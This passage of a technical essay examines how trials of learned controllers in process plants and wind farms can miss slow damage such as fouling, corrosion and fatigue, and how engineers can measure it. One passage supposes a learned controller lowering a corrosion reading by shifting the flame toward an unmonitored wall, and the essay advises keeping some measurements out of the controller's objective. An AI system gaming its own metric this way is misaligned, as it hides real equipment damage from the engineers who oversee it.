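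Compensating for decay also misleads models trained on plant records. Once operators raise the temperature in response, the temperature contains information about the decay that the model is supposed to predict. Bogojeski and colleagues warn that such a model may look more accurate in tests than it will be in use.

### Cleaning dates can decide a trial

Suppose R rises steadily from zero to 0.0004 between yearly cleanings. The incumbent runs for the last three months before a cleaning, and the learned controller runs for the first three months after it. The average R is 0.00035 for the incumbent and 0.00005 for the learned controller, so the average U is about 426 W/m²K for the incumbent and 488 W/m²K for the learned controller. The learned controller appears to improve heat transfer by 15 percent even if the two controllers are identical.

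Starting late in a cycle has the opposite effect. In the catalyst example, the temperature has to rise by 2.4 K in the first three months but by 4.1 K between months 12 and 15. A controller that takes over after a year would appear to wear the catalyst out faster than its predecessor did.

A shutdown can also erase the evidence of how much silt the new controller left, if a crew washes out the exchanger before anyone examines the deposit. The reset may also be incomplete, as in the BASF reactor, so the next controller starts with coke left from the previous controller's run. Bogojeski and colleagues describe how a short period of low flow and high temperature can leave small patches of coke that barely affect heat transfer but speed up later deposition. If the learned controller leaves such patches and the incumbent then takes over, the plant's records will show faster fouling under the incumbent.

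The time between cleanings is an unreliable measure too. BASF's operators sometimes burned off the coke early or late for operational reasons. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hydrotreating Optimization-1* describes a refinery unit where one catalyst run lasted only 178 days, and the staff suspected metals in the feed. For the next run, they changed how an upstream unit ran, added a layer of catalyst to catch the metals, and made the operating conditions milder. If the refinery had also installed a new controller between those runs, nobody could have worked out its effect by comparing the run lengths.

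Engineers can compare the controllers at the same deposit or catalyst age by running each for a full maintenance cycle in turn. However, a single cycle can last two years or more in a unit that treats oil with hydrogen.

### Charging the controller for damage

Engineers can put a price on fouling, as the heat-pump controller described earlier did for compressor starts:

step cost = energy cost + p·ΔR

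Here ΔR is the predicted growth of the deposit during the step, and p is its price. At the river-water plant, a cleaning costs €15,000 and is needed when heat transfer has dropped by 20 percent. With U₀ = 500, that drop means R = 0.0005, so p is €30 for each 0.000001 of resistance. Slow pumping saves €2.44 of electricity an hour. If it shortens the time between cleanings from twelve months to four, it adds €3.42 an hour in fouling costs, which is more than it saves, so the controller keeps the pump at full speed.

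Recent controllers use objectives of this kind. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes control of a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. A conventional controller follows the power target, and a learned one adds corrections. One version is trained with penalties for degradation, and another with the penalty weights set to zero. Comparing the two can show how the penalties change the controller's behaviour, but checking whether the penalties match actual wear requires inspecting real pumps.

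*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) trains a supervisory controller for a simulated nuclear plant, using a fast approximate model of pump wear. The software simulates 60 months of operation in about a second, but this helps only if the wear model is accurate. Lozano Santamaria and Macchietto choose heat exchanger flows and cleaning dates together in *Online integration of optimal cleaning scheduling and control of heat exchanger networks*.

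A controller that accounts for the cost of damage may still run the plant harder. Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners suffer penalties when overtreating diesel* (2007), by two employees of the catalyst maker Albemarle, simulates a unit that processes 14,000 barrels of diesel a day, using $1.3 million worth of catalyst that should last 23 months. Processing 5 percent more shortens the run, but at the article's margin of $5 a barrel it earns about an extra $1.3 million a year, roughly the cost of the whole catalyst load. Even after the extra shutdown costs, wearing the catalyst out faster may be more profitable.

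### When the damage model is wrong

Putting a price on damage protects the plant only if the predicted damage is roughly right. The river-water controller slows the pump if its model predicts eight months between cleanings at the slower speed, because the predicted gain is €13,900 a year. If the true interval is four months, running at that speed loses the plant €8,600 a year.

The opposite error, predicting too much fouling, can last longer. If the model predicts four months and the true figure is twelve, the controller never slows the pump, and the plant gives up €21,400 a year. The controller also never collects the data that would correct the model, whereas a model that predicts too little fouling eventually leads to a dirty exchanger that somebody notices.

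Optimisation makes errors more harmful by using up the plant's margin. With the constants in the crude-oil table, a film temperature of 230 °C and no other limits, the model predicts no fouling at or above about 77 percent of full speed. A controller that saves pumping power will therefore settle at about 77 percent. At that speed, R reaches 0.0004 in 72 days if the film is actually 10 °C hotter than modelled, but the same error would do no harm at full speed.

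Errors of this size are plausible. A temperature error of 10 °C changes the deposition rate by 37 percent in this model, and Wilson and colleagues list predictions to within 20 percent as a goal for an ideal fouling model. Plant records may also contain too few examples of the slowest damage for a model to learn from. The BASF data covered 327 usable cycles between burn-offs but only three batches of catalyst.

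Engineers can update the model as the plant ages. According to the refining magazine PTQ (2025), models fitted to a fresh catalyst need these updates to stay accurate through its life, and the decay itself is hard to model. Santamaria and Macchietto note in *Stability of optimal closed-loop cleaning scheduling and control* that inaccurate models and changing operations often force revisions to both the cleaning schedule and the controls. Frequent updates correct the controller's estimate of the current deposit more easily than its predictions for untested speeds.

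### When the new strategy keeps the plant cleaner

A trial that omits a cost can also make a good strategy look bad. Suppose the river-water operators had always run the pump at 80 percent and cleaned the exchanger every four months. A learned controller raises the pump to full speed, and the exchanger then needs cleaning only once a year. The plant pays €21,400 more for electricity but saves €30,000 on cleaning, a gain of €8,600 a year. A four-week trial would show only the extra electricity cost of about €1,640, and the owners would probably reject the controller.

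A similar mistake is possible with catalysts. In the Albemarle simulation, making diesel with 6.3 parts per million of sulphur instead of the intended 7 shortened the catalyst's life as much as the extra 5 percent of feed did. A controller that stopped this unnecessary treatment would produce diesel with slightly more sulphur from the first day, still within the specification. Most of the benefit would come only at the end of the run, because the catalyst would last longer.

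How long a trial needs to detect a benefit from faster pumping depends partly on whether the flow removes old deposits or only prevents new ones. If it removes them, as in Crittenden's stirred cell, heat transfer may improve within weeks. If it only prevents new ones, the existing deposits remain until the next cleaning, and the clearest evidence comes afterwards, when the deposit grows back more slowly.

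## Corrosion and fatigue

Corrosion (the chemical loss of metal) and fatigue (damage from repeated loading) shorten equipment's life while output and efficiency stay normal. They are therefore harder to notice than fouling in a heat exchanger, which eventually reduces heat transfer. A corroding pipe can lose a fifth of its wall thickness and still carry the same flow at the same pressure, and a shaft with a small crack delivers as much power as a sound one. A learned controller that speeds up corrosion or fatigue can look successful until something leaks or breaks.

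### How fast a wall runs out

For corrosion, engineers estimate how long a pipe or vessel will last with a simple formula:

remaining life = (present thickness − minimum thickness) / corrosion rate

A pipe's minimum wall thickness is the thinnest wall that can safely hold the pressure. Suppose a pipe's wall is 9 mm thick, must be at least 7 mm, and loses 0.1 mm a year to corrosion. The pipe has 20 years left. If a new control strategy raises the corrosion rate to 0.4 mm a year, it has five. At €200,000 per replacement, the cost of the pipe rises from €10,000 to €40,000 a year, so a strategy that saves €20,000 a year on energy would lose €10,000 a year overall.

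Faster corrosion doesn't always cost the owners money. A pipe with 6 mm of spare wall thickness that would last 60 years at the old corrosion rate might last only 15 at the new one, but that is long enough if the plant is due to close in 12 years. To judge whether a faster rate matters, the owners also need to know the spare thickness.

Over a 90-day trial, corrosion removes about 0.10 mm of metal at the higher rate and 0.025 mm at the lower one. The difference is 0.07 mm, roughly the width of a human hair.

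Inspectors usually measure a wall with ultrasound, by timing the echo from its far side. BINDT's *Guidelines for Detection and Monitoring of Corrosion and Determination of Material Thickness* (2015), from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, gives the accuracy that a technician with a hand-held probe can expect on walls up to 10 mm thick. In the worst case, the errors of two readings point in opposite directions and add up:

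| Surface | Accuracy of one reading | Worst error in the change between two readings | Time until the extra loss exceeds that error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | ±0.1 mm | 0.2 mm | 8 months |
| Poor | ±0.5 mm | 1.0 mm | 3 years 4 months |

Many surfaces on working equipment are too rough for the first row to apply. In the second row, the pipe has lost two-thirds of its spare 2 mm by the time the extra corrosion is unmistakable. BINDT also tells technicians to round readings down to one decimal place, and that 0.1 mm step is larger than the trial's 0.07 mm.

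A coat of paint that adds 0.3 mm to every reading does not affect the calculated corrosion rate, provided every inspection uses the same technique, because the error cancels. Errors in position do affect the rate, because corroded metal can vary a lot in thickness over a few millimetres. If a paint blister covers the marked spot, the technician measures a nearby spot instead, and the two readings then come from different metal. Gajdacsi (2015), in *High Accuracy Ultrasonic Degradation Monitoring*, cites reports that manual readings vary by up to ±1 mm.

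Inspectors allow for measurement error with a safety margin. *In-service corrosion assessment for high-temperature plant components* describes a conservative tolerance for operator error and inconsistency. Subtracting 0.5 mm from the reading in the example would cut the pipe's estimated life from 20 years to 15. This margin protects the pipe, but it doesn't help engineers determine which controller's operation caused the thinning.

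Averaging many readings helps if the whole system corrodes evenly. Averaging 100 spots cuts the random error to a tenth of a single reading's. But corrosion often concentrates at bends and junctions, and if only one of the 100 spots corrodes faster, the average changes by less than 0.001 mm.

### Sensors that stay in place

A permanently attached sensor removes the positioning error and can take readings every day. In Gajdacsi's laboratory corrosion experiments, such a sensor reliably detected a loss of 0.001 mm even when the temperature varied by about 4 °C. A pipe corroding at 0.4 mm a year loses that much in a day. Gajdacsi concludes that the methods in the thesis help cut the time needed to detect a corrosion rate of 0.1 mm a year to a few days.

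Corrosion also roughens the inside of the wall, which distorts the echo. In one set of simulations with a true rate equivalent to 1 mm a year, 90 percent of the measured rates would have been between about 0.75 and 1.1 mm a year. Even with errors of that size, it would be easy to tell 0.1 mm a year from 0.4 mm a year.

*Observation of flow dependent corrosion rate by ultrasound corrosion monitoring* reports a six-month trial on a gas-plant pipeline, with four readings a day. Even in harder field conditions, the system could detect changes in the corrosion rate within three weeks. A 90-day trial could therefore give each controller two turns, each long enough to measure its effect on the corrosion rate.

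Slow damage cancels out when an alternating trial compares costs, but not when it compares corrosion rates, because the metal lost during a turn depends mostly on how the plant was run in that turn. The corrosion rate has to respond quickly to a handover for this comparison to work, and it may not if a protective layer on the metal takes weeks to form or dissolve. The sensors also have to be where the metal is thinning, and engineers have to choose those places before the trial.

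### Acid-gas removal at Fadhili

Engineers could use these sensors at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa has installed several learned controllers, which it calls AI agents. The agents control a unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In such a unit, the gas rises through a column while a solution of amine, a chemical that binds acid gases, flows down through it. The solution then goes to a second column, where heat from steam drives off the acid gases, and pumps return the solution to the first column.

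Yokogawa announced the deployment on 29 October 2025, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and extended their control in three phases until the agents ran the core of the process. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that the plant initially used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, ran more steadily, and needed much less manual intervention. It gives no baseline for the savings and describes the evaluation as unfinished.

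It isn't clear what "amine usage" means. It could be the amount of solution that the pumps circulate, or the amount of fresh amine that the plant buys to replace losses. If it is circulation, the saving raises a question about corrosion. Acid-gas loading is the amount of acid gas that each unit of amine carries:

loading after absorption = loading before absorption + acid gas removed / amine circulated

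Suppose each mole of amine enters the first column carrying 0.05 moles of acid gas and picks up another 0.35, so it leaves with a loading of 0.40. If the plant removes the same acid gas with less amine, each mole has to carry more:

| Amine circulated | Loading after absorption |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 85% | 0.46 |

Using less steam could raise the loading further, because the second column may leave more acid gas in the solution. If the loading before absorption rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the value in the last row becomes 0.49.

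Acid gases are the main reason an amine solution attacks steel, so a higher loading might speed up corrosion. The size of the effect depends on the amine, the temperature, the steel and the flow speed, and slower flow might reduce corrosion in some pipes. The operators may also have previously circulated far more amine than the plant needed, in which case the new loading could still be well within what the steel tolerates.

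If the new strategy saves fresh amine instead, it might protect the equipment. Engineer Live's *AI agency* claims that less of the amine breaks down and that maintenance needs fall, but gives no data for either. Some breakdown products are corrosive, so less breakdown could plausibly reduce maintenance.

Nobody has reported a corrosion problem at Fadhili. The trial should still check for one, because the reported savings would be the same whether the pipes had 20 years left or five. Comparing the acid-gas loading in each part of the unit under the old control and under the agents would show whether there is reason to worry. If the loading has risen, wall sensors where the solution is richest and hottest could measure the effect.

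Later reports don't settle the question. Engineer Live still describes the results as preliminary. Arab News' *Aramco’s AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value, official says* (2026) attributes nearly half of a year's $5.3 billion in technology value to AI, but that company-wide total doesn't show the condition of the walls in one gas unit.

### Integrity operating windows

Process plants already have a tool for this kind of question. An integrity operating window is a set of limits on process conditions, chosen to keep damage to equipment slow and predictable. API RP 584, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, covers how to set the limits and sorts them into three levels by how quickly somebody has to respond. For the amine unit in the example, they might be:

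| Level | Invented limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Loading above 0.55 | Operators reduce it immediately |
| Standard | Loading above 0.45 for more than a day | Operators correct it within a set time and tell the corrosion engineer |
| Informational | Monthly average loading rising | Specialists review the trend |

Unlike a safety trip, an integrity window also covers conditions that are harmless for an hour but harmful over a year, so its limits depend on duration as well as value. To set them, engineers list the ways each piece of equipment can deteriorate and work out which measured variables control each one. Many of these limits can be used directly in a learned controller's operating envelope.

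A controller can cause a lot of damage without exceeding a limit. Suppose the pipe in the first example corrodes at 0.1 mm a year at a loading of 0.40 and at 0.4 mm a year at 0.45. Both loadings are within the standard limit. The operators keep the loading at 0.40 but let it reach 0.45 for 5 percent of the time, so the pipe corrodes at an average of 0.115 mm a year and lasts about 17 years. The learned controller saves the most energy by holding the loading at 0.45 all the time, which shortens the pipe's life to five years.

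The limit of 0.45 worked only because the operators seldom ran the plant there. Before a trial, engineers should recalculate the equipment's life as if the controller will hold the plant at each limit permanently. They can then tighten the limit, restrict the hours spent near it, or put a price on the corrosion, as they can for fouling.

The window also covers only the kinds of damage engineers have listed. A strategy that takes the plant into unfamiliar conditions may cause other kinds. At San Onofre, for example, the new steam generators were damaged when their tubes vibrated in an unexpected direction.

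### Counting load cycles

Metal and composite parts can crack under loads far too small to break them at once, if the loads repeat often enough. Each rise and fall is a cycle, and the difference between its highest and lowest load is the load range. For many materials, the number of cycles that a part survives follows a power law:

N = C / S^m

N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the load range, C is a constant for the part, and m is the exponent, which measures how strongly life depends on load. *Load assessment of a wind farm considering negative and positive yaw misalignment* (Thedin, Barter and colleagues, 2025) uses m = 4 for the steel parts of a wind turbine and m = 10 for its composite blades.

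Real loads vary in size, so engineers add up the damage with Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles of the first size that the part has been through, and N₁ is the number of that size it could survive. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. If every load range changes by the same percentage, a part that would have lasted 20 years fares as follows:

| Change in load range | Damage at m = 4 | Life | Damage at m = 10 | Life |
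| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10% | × 0.66 | 30 years | × 0.35 | 57 years |
| +5% | × 1.22 | 16 years | × 1.63 | 12 years |
| +20% | × 2.07 | 10 years | × 6.19 | 3 years |

Ninety days of normal operation use up about 1.2 percent of a 20-year fatigue life. If load ranges are 20 percent larger, the same period uses up 2.6 percent when damage scales with the fourth power of load range, and 7.6 percent when it scales with the tenth. In either case, the part survives the trial unless it was already close to failure, probably without a detectable crack.

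Large cycles do a disproportionate share of the damage. If a part goes through 1,000 cycles of size 10 and ten cycles of size 30, the ten large cycles do 45 percent of the damage at an exponent of 4 and 99.8 percent at an exponent of 10. A short trial that misses a few gusts or emergency stops can therefore badly underestimate the damage to a blade.

For the same reason, more frequent pressure swings don't necessarily cause more fatigue damage. If a learned controller causes ten times as many swings as the existing one, but each is half as large, fatigue damage at an exponent of 4 falls by more than a third (10/2⁴ ≈ 0.63). But the valves travel five times as far, so their seals may wear out sooner.

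Miner's rule is approximate because it ignores the order of the loads, although one large load can start a crack that many small ones then extend. It also assumes the part doesn't change, although corrosion thins it. When the 9 mm pipe has corroded to 7 mm, the same pressure swing stresses the wall about 29 percent more, and at an exponent of 4 each swing does 2.7 times the damage.

### Starts and stops in power plants

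Power station operators have long dealt with fatigue caused by control decisions. When a cold boiler or turbine starts, the surface of its thick steel heats faster than the inside, and the uneven expansion stresses the metal. In 2012, when growing wind and solar output was making coal and gas plants start and stop more often, the US laboratory NREL published a study of the costs of this cycling.

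The number of starts is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose the metal warms by 400 °C in a cold start and by 100 °C in a hot start, when the plant is still warm from its last run. If stress is proportional to the temperature change and damage is proportional to the fourth power of stress, one cold start does as much damage as 256 hot ones. The true ratio depends on the steel and how fast it heats, and the relation between stress and damage is different at very large stresses.

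A learned controller trained with the same penalty for every start favors one cold start over twenty hot ones, even though the twenty together would do only 8 percent as much damage. A penalty based on the temperature change avoids this. It would also assess more fairly controllers like the one at the ETA Research Factory, which switched its units on far more often in simulation than rule-based control did.

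### Measured loads on two steered turbines

Wake steering changes the loads on both the turned turbine and the one behind it. Dana, Ivanov and Doubrawa (2022), in *Lifetime fatigue response due to wake steering*, measured those changes on two full-size 1.5-megawatt turbines.

The researchers switched steering on and off every hour at the front turbine. Strain gauges on both turbines took 50 readings a second of bending in the blades and main shaft and twisting in the shaft and tower top. Fatigue takes years to break a shaft, but hourly switching was suitable for studying it because the load responds to steering within seconds or minutes. The researchers could therefore assign almost every load cycle to the control mode that caused it.

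They kept ten-minute records in which the wind came from the right direction and both turbines were producing power normally. That left about 65 hours without steering and 68 hours with it. They counted the load cycles, weighted them by how often each wind speed occurs in a standard wind climate, and scaled the result to 20 years. To compare the modes, they used the damage-equivalent load, the single constant load range that would do the same damage as the real mixture:

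DEL = [ (n₁·L₁^m + n₂·L₂^m + …) / n ]^(1/m)

Here n₁ is the number of cycles with load range L₁, and n is the number of cycles in the constant load.

Some loads on the front turbine rose under steering, while most of those on the rear turbine fell. The main shaft's load changed the most, but it rose by less than 8 percent even with steering on all the time. Damage rises faster than load. At the exponent of 4 that the researchers used for steel, an 8 percent rise in load means 36 percent more damage.

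The wind at this site suits steering for only about 16 percent of the year. The extra damage to the shaft over a year is therefore less than 6 percent (0.16 × 36), which would shorten a 20-year life by about a year. For the two turbines together, every load changed by less than 0.5 percent, and all fell slightly except the bending of the blades in the direction of the wind.

Dana and colleagues point out that the combined figure can mislead, because less wear on the rear turbine doesn't help the owners if the front turbine's shaft fails early. They conclude that steering had no adverse effect on the fatigue life of either turbine. That is reasonable given how small the changes were, but the estimate scales up only 65 hours of data about 2,700 times. For the front turbine without steering, there are only six ten-minute records at 9 metres per second and none at 20 metres per second or above.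 The lack of high-speed data matters less than it seems, because turbines generally steer only in weaker winds, so storms should load them about equally with or without steering.

Using only data from normal power production is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to copy the method, because it excludes starts, stops and faults, which can produce some of the largest fatigue cycles. If a learned controller caused more emergency stops, the analysis would miss the fatigue damage they added.

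### Which way to turn the turbine

Thedin and colleagues studied the loads in more detail by simulating five 15-megawatt turbines in a row. They tried 11 wind directions and 21 steering angles at a single wind speed of 8.6 metres per second. The first three turbines turned by the full angle, the fourth by half, and the last faced the wind.

The direction in which the turbines turned mattered a great deal. The angle is positive when a turbine turns anticlockwise, seen from above. In the best group of cases, where the wind direction and the angle were both positive, the damage-equivalent load on the main shaft was up to 25 percent lower than for a turbine facing an undisturbed wind. With an exponent of 4, a load 25 percent lower causes about a third of the damage.

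The mirror image of these cases, with both signs negative, produced 1 to 2 percent more power but much larger loads:

| Part | Load compared with the mirror-image case | Exponent | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main shaft | up to 50% higher | 4 | up to 5.1 times |
| Blade root | up to 18% higher | 10 | up to 5.2 times |
| Tower base, bending | up to 8% higher | 4 | up to 1.4 times |

The asymmetry comes from the rotation of the blades. Gravity and the wind load the falling blades in the same direction. The slow air of a wake lowers the peak of this combined load if it covers the side where the blades fall. If the wake covers the rising side instead, the falling blades are in the full wind and the peaks grow.

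When the wind direction is negative, steering the turbines in the positive direction reduces power by up to about 2 percent but can lower some loads by more than 25 percent. A controller trained only to maximise energy would avoid this power loss, because its objective does not include the extra damage from higher loads.

These figures show whether loads rise or fall, but they shouldn't serve as forecasts for a real wind farm. The simulations cover one wind speed and one row of turbines, and leave out how wind direction changes with height. For this reason, Thedin and colleagues did not calculate lifetime fatigue.

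They also describe a consensus in the literature that steering lowers most loads on the front turbines and raises them on the ones behind, which is the opposite of what Dana and colleagues measured. The studies differ in turbines, spacing, steering angles and the parts they examine, and a wake that covers only half of a rotor can load it more than one that covers all of it. An owner therefore can't safely assume from earlier studies whether a particular load will rise or fall, and needs strain gauges on both turbines.

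Once engineers have a model of the loads, they can include fatigue in the controller's objective. *Quasi-static closed-loop wind-farm control for combined power and fatigue optimization* (2023) did this in simulation, using a precalculated table of fatigue loads for a 10-megawatt turbine. The controller reduced fatigue at the blade root without a significant loss of power, which suggests that some of the damage from energy-only control can be avoided if the table is accurate for the turbine. For a blade with a fatigue exponent of 10, a table that underestimates load ranges by 10 percent underestimates the damage by about 65 percent.

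## What to measure during a trial

A plant's electricity meter shows nothing unusual while silt settles in a heat exchanger or a pipe wall gets thinner. Before a trial starts, engineers therefore have to identify the problems that the new strategy could worsen but its objective doesn't cover, and choose a measurement for each one.

### Tracing where a cost could have moved

A saving on one measure can show up as an expense somewhere else. Kumar, Besuner and colleagues (2012) give an example from power stations in *Power Plant Cycling Costs*. Operators routinely track the heat rate, the fuel burned per unit of electricity, and often invest in keeping it low. That work replaces many parts that starts and stops have damaged, so the heat rate stays low and the cost of the damage appears in the capital budget.

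Engineers can look for such transfers in five steps:

1. List every way the strategy could lower its measured cost, including false ones such as a meter that reads low.
2. For each, ask what the old practice was getting for the money.
3. Check whether the cost could have moved to equipment life, product quality, another unit, emissions or labour.
4. For each possible destination, choose an indicator that would change early, and write down how much it should change if the cost has moved there.
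5. Calculate how long the indicator needs to show that change. If it needs longer than the trial, find a better one, or record that the trial will not test that cost.

Electricity use could fall when the river-water pump is slowed because the water meets less friction, the exchanger delivers less cooling, or another machine, on a different meter, does part of the cooling. The pump's meter could also read low at reduced speed, which a second meter would reveal. The friction saving is real, but the faster flow may also have been scouring deposits off the exchanger.

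| Where the cost could move | What would happen | Indicator | When it would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment life | Silt settles in the exchanger | Heat transfer, compared at one pump speed | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Equipment life | The pump shakes at 80 percent speed | Vibration sensor on the bearings | First hour |
| Product quality | The product leaves too warm once the cooling valve is fully open | Valve opening, product temperature, laboratory samples | First hot day |
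| Another unit | A refrigerated tank downstream finishes the cooling | The refrigeration unit's electricity meter | First hot day |
| Emissions | Warmer water returns to the river | Thermometer at the outfall | First hour |
| Labour | Crews clear blocked strainers more often | Maintenance hours, logged by task | 1 to 3 months |

The emissions row is easy to overlook. At full pump speed, the water enters at 14 °C and leaves at 23 °C. If the pump slows and a fifth less water carries the same heat, the water leaves at about 25 °C. That could breach a discharge permit in August, but the pump's objective doesn't include any effect on the river. Engineers can often find rows they missed by looking at why operators rejected advice.

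### What each instrument can detect

| Instrument | What it detects | How soon | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat-transfer calculation | Fouling | Weeks | Small patches of deposit |
| Corrosion probe | The present rate of metal loss | Hours | Corrosion anywhere else |
| Corrosion coupon | Total metal loss while it is in place | Weeks to months | When the loss happened |
| Vibration sensor | Resonance, imbalance, worn bearings | Seconds for resonance, months for wear | Fouling and most corrosion |
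| Strain gauge | The size and number of load cycles | Hours | Rare large loads that the trial doesn't include |
| Valve-travel counter | Extra valve movement | First day | How much movement the seals can stand |
| Laboratory sample | Changes in composition | Hours to days | Brief faults between samples |
| Mass or energy balance | Material or heat that goes missing | Hours to days | Losses smaller than the meters' errors |
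| Inspection before and after | The actual condition of the equipment | End of the trial | Which controller did the damage, if both ran |

The heat-transfer calculation needs only thermometers and a flow meter:

U = (flow × heat capacity × temperature rise of the water) / (area × mean temperature difference)

Suppose 80 kg of water a second warms by 11.25 °C in an exchanger with 400 m² of surface, and the product is on average 20 °C warmer than the water. With a heat capacity of 4.18 kJ per kilogram per degree, the water takes up about 3,760 kW, so the overall heat transfer coefficient, U, is 470 W/m²K. A fall in U at the same flow suggests fouling.

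A valve-travel counter adds up a valve's movements in both directions. If operators move a valve by 2 percent every 15 minutes, it travels 192 percent of its range in a day. A controller that moves it by 0.5 percent every ten seconds makes it travel 4,320 percent, even if the valve's average position is the same.

Some losses need to be measured close to where they occur. Suppose a controller saves steam in a distillation column by letting an extra 5 kg of product an hour, out of 1,000 kg, leave with the waste. A mass balance can't detect a 0.5 percent loss with flow meters accurate to 1 percent. But if the waste stream is only 100 kg an hour, its product content rises from, say, 1 percent to about 6 percent, which a laboratory can detect in a sample the same day.

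### Corrosion probes in a coal boiler

A corrosion coupon is a piece of metal that engineers measure before and after leaving it in the plant. A probe can follow the corrosion rate continuously. One type uses the small natural fluctuations in voltage and current that occur as metal corrodes. In *NOx Control Options and Integration for US Coal Fired Boilers*, Bockelie, Davis and colleagues (2004) report on six such probes in the 1,300-megawatt boiler of the Gavin power plant, with three coupons beside each. They chose the locations using a computer model of the furnace and a map of existing corrosion.

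The measured rate rose with the boiler's load, fell when the boiler shut down in November 2003, and rose again after the restart. The probes responded to these changes within hours. Rates differed greatly between two places on the same wall, which agreed with earlier ultrasonic measurements of the tubes. A single probe could therefore have given a very misleading picture of the boiler.

In March 2004 one corrosion probe read almost zero because slag had covered it. The slag insulated the probe from the furnace's heat, so it cooled to below about 200 °C instead of the intended 430 °C or so. Anyone who saw only the corrosion rate could have credited a new control strategy with stopping the corrosion. The probe's temperature revealed the fault, which is a good reason to record the temperature with every reading.

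Operators can check the probes against coupons over longer periods. *Boiler Corrosion and Monitoring* describes correlating electrochemical sensor readings with those from probes that measure metal loss, so that operators can follow the effect of a change in real time.

### How long a steady trend takes to detect

Suppose an indicator drifts by b a day, and each daily reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Engineers fit a straight line to n daily readings. The standard error of its slope is about σ·√(12/n³). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drift at the 5 percent significance level, they need a drift of about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

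n = (9.7·σ / b)^(2/3) days

The slow pump loses money if the exchanger needs cleaning more often than about every five months. If cleaning is due once the exchanger has lost 20 percent of its heat transfer, it loses 0.13 percent a day with a five-month interval and 0.16 percent with a four-month one. Detecting that difference of about 0.03 percent a day takes 47 days if the daily noise is 1 percent, and 138 days if it is 5 percent. Telling a four-month interval from a twelve-month one takes 20 days at the lower noise level and 58 at the higher.

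A similar drift is much harder to detect in the plant's total cost. With daily noise of 10 percent, detecting the same 0.03 drift takes 219 days. Measuring the exchanger directly can therefore save more time than analyzing the energy bill better.

Real readings are rarely independent, because a muddy river today is probably muddy tomorrow. Several high readings in a row can then look like the start of a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, work this out for environmental records such as ozone measurements. If φ is the correlation between one reading and the next, the required time grows by a factor of about

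[ (1 + φ) / (1 − φ) ]^(1/3)

| Daily noise | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 47 days | 68 days | 98 days |
| 5% | 138 days | 199 days | 286 days |

Taking readings every five minutes doesn't solve the problem, because 288 readings from one muddy day share most of their error. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) calculates how much the uncertainty of a trend grows under several patterns of correlation, including one in which the correlation fades very slowly.

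Engineers also have to estimate φ, and estimates from short records are imprecise. In one example, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detecting a trend takes 13.6 years of data, but when φ is estimated from only 24 monthly readings, the 95 percent interval for that figure runs from 9 to 20 years. A plant with years of records from the incumbent control strategy can estimate the required trial length much more precisely.

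The formula also assumes that the drift is steady. It does not account for an exchanger that stays clean for 200 days and then starts to foul, or for a seasonal change that looks like a trend because the trial covers only part of a year.

### When the sensor drifts

Thermometer drift can be mistaken for this kind of damage. The water in the slowed exchanger warms by 11.25 °C. If the outlet thermometer drifts down by 0.1 °C a month, the calculated heat falls by 0.9 percent a month, or 0.03 percent a day, which is enough to account for the difference between cleaning every five months and every four. Upward drift at the same rate can hide that much real fouling.

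Luo and colleagues found a way to detect sensor drift in ordinary data from the Trane trials. All the chillers feed a common pipe, so when only one is running, the thermometer at its outlet should agree with the one in the pipe. The readings did not always agree, and in one case the relation between them changed abruptly when the chillers' sensors were recalibrated. The comparison shows that at least one sensor is wrong but not which one, and a small difference may be real because the sensors sit in slightly different places.

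An energy balance provides a similar check on the river-water exchanger. Whether the exchanger is clean or dirty, the product loses as much heat as the water gains, apart from small losses to the surroundings. Fouling therefore lowers U without changing this balance, whereas a drifting thermometer makes the two calculated heat flows differ.

Recalibration in the middle of a trial can do as much harm as drift. Correcting a thermometer that reads 0.3 °C low immediately raises the calculated heat by 2.7 percent, which would hide about 16 days of fouling in the four-month case. Allowing for such a sudden shift makes a trend harder to estimate, and Weatherhead and colleagues find that it can lengthen the time needed to detect one by 50 percent or more. Changes in instruments can also produce a statistically significant trend where none exists, according to Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis*.

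Engineers should calibrate the sensors before and after the trial, and record each one's error before adjusting it. If they have to replace a sensor midway, they can run the old and new ones together for a week. Luo and colleagues turned the data faults they found at their first site into a checklist, which made the same work much quicker at the second.

### Measurements to keep from the controller

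An indicator is a useful check only while nobody is optimising it. Reaction Engineering International (2019) describes a boiler sensor that measures metal loss, heat flux, temperature and deposits together. In a related project, the company set out to develop control logic that uses such monitoring to limit metal loss from boiler tubes. That could protect the boiler, but a learned controller might lower the reading by moving the flame towards a section of wall without a sensor.

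Engineers should therefore keep some measurements out of the controller's inputs and training objective, and avoid using them to choose between versions. Picking the version with the lowest measured corrosion favours versions that scored well by chance, as does picking the one with the lowest predicted cost in shadow mode. The measurement can then no longer serve as independent evidence.

If a measurement is withheld from the controller, the controller can't use it to avoid damage. Two sensors can resolve this, one for the controller and one for the engineers alone, preferably in a different place and of a different type. Many plants already have spare measurements, as the Trane sites did. Alarms and safety trips should use any reading that helps, since failing to prevent an accident is worse than spoiling a comparison.

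### Outcomes that should not change

Engineers can also measure something that the new controller shouldn't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative-control outcome. If it changes anyway, something other than the controller probably changed during the trial. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for an outcome that can detect confounding: the treatment must not cause it, and it must be open to the same confounders as the outcome of interest.

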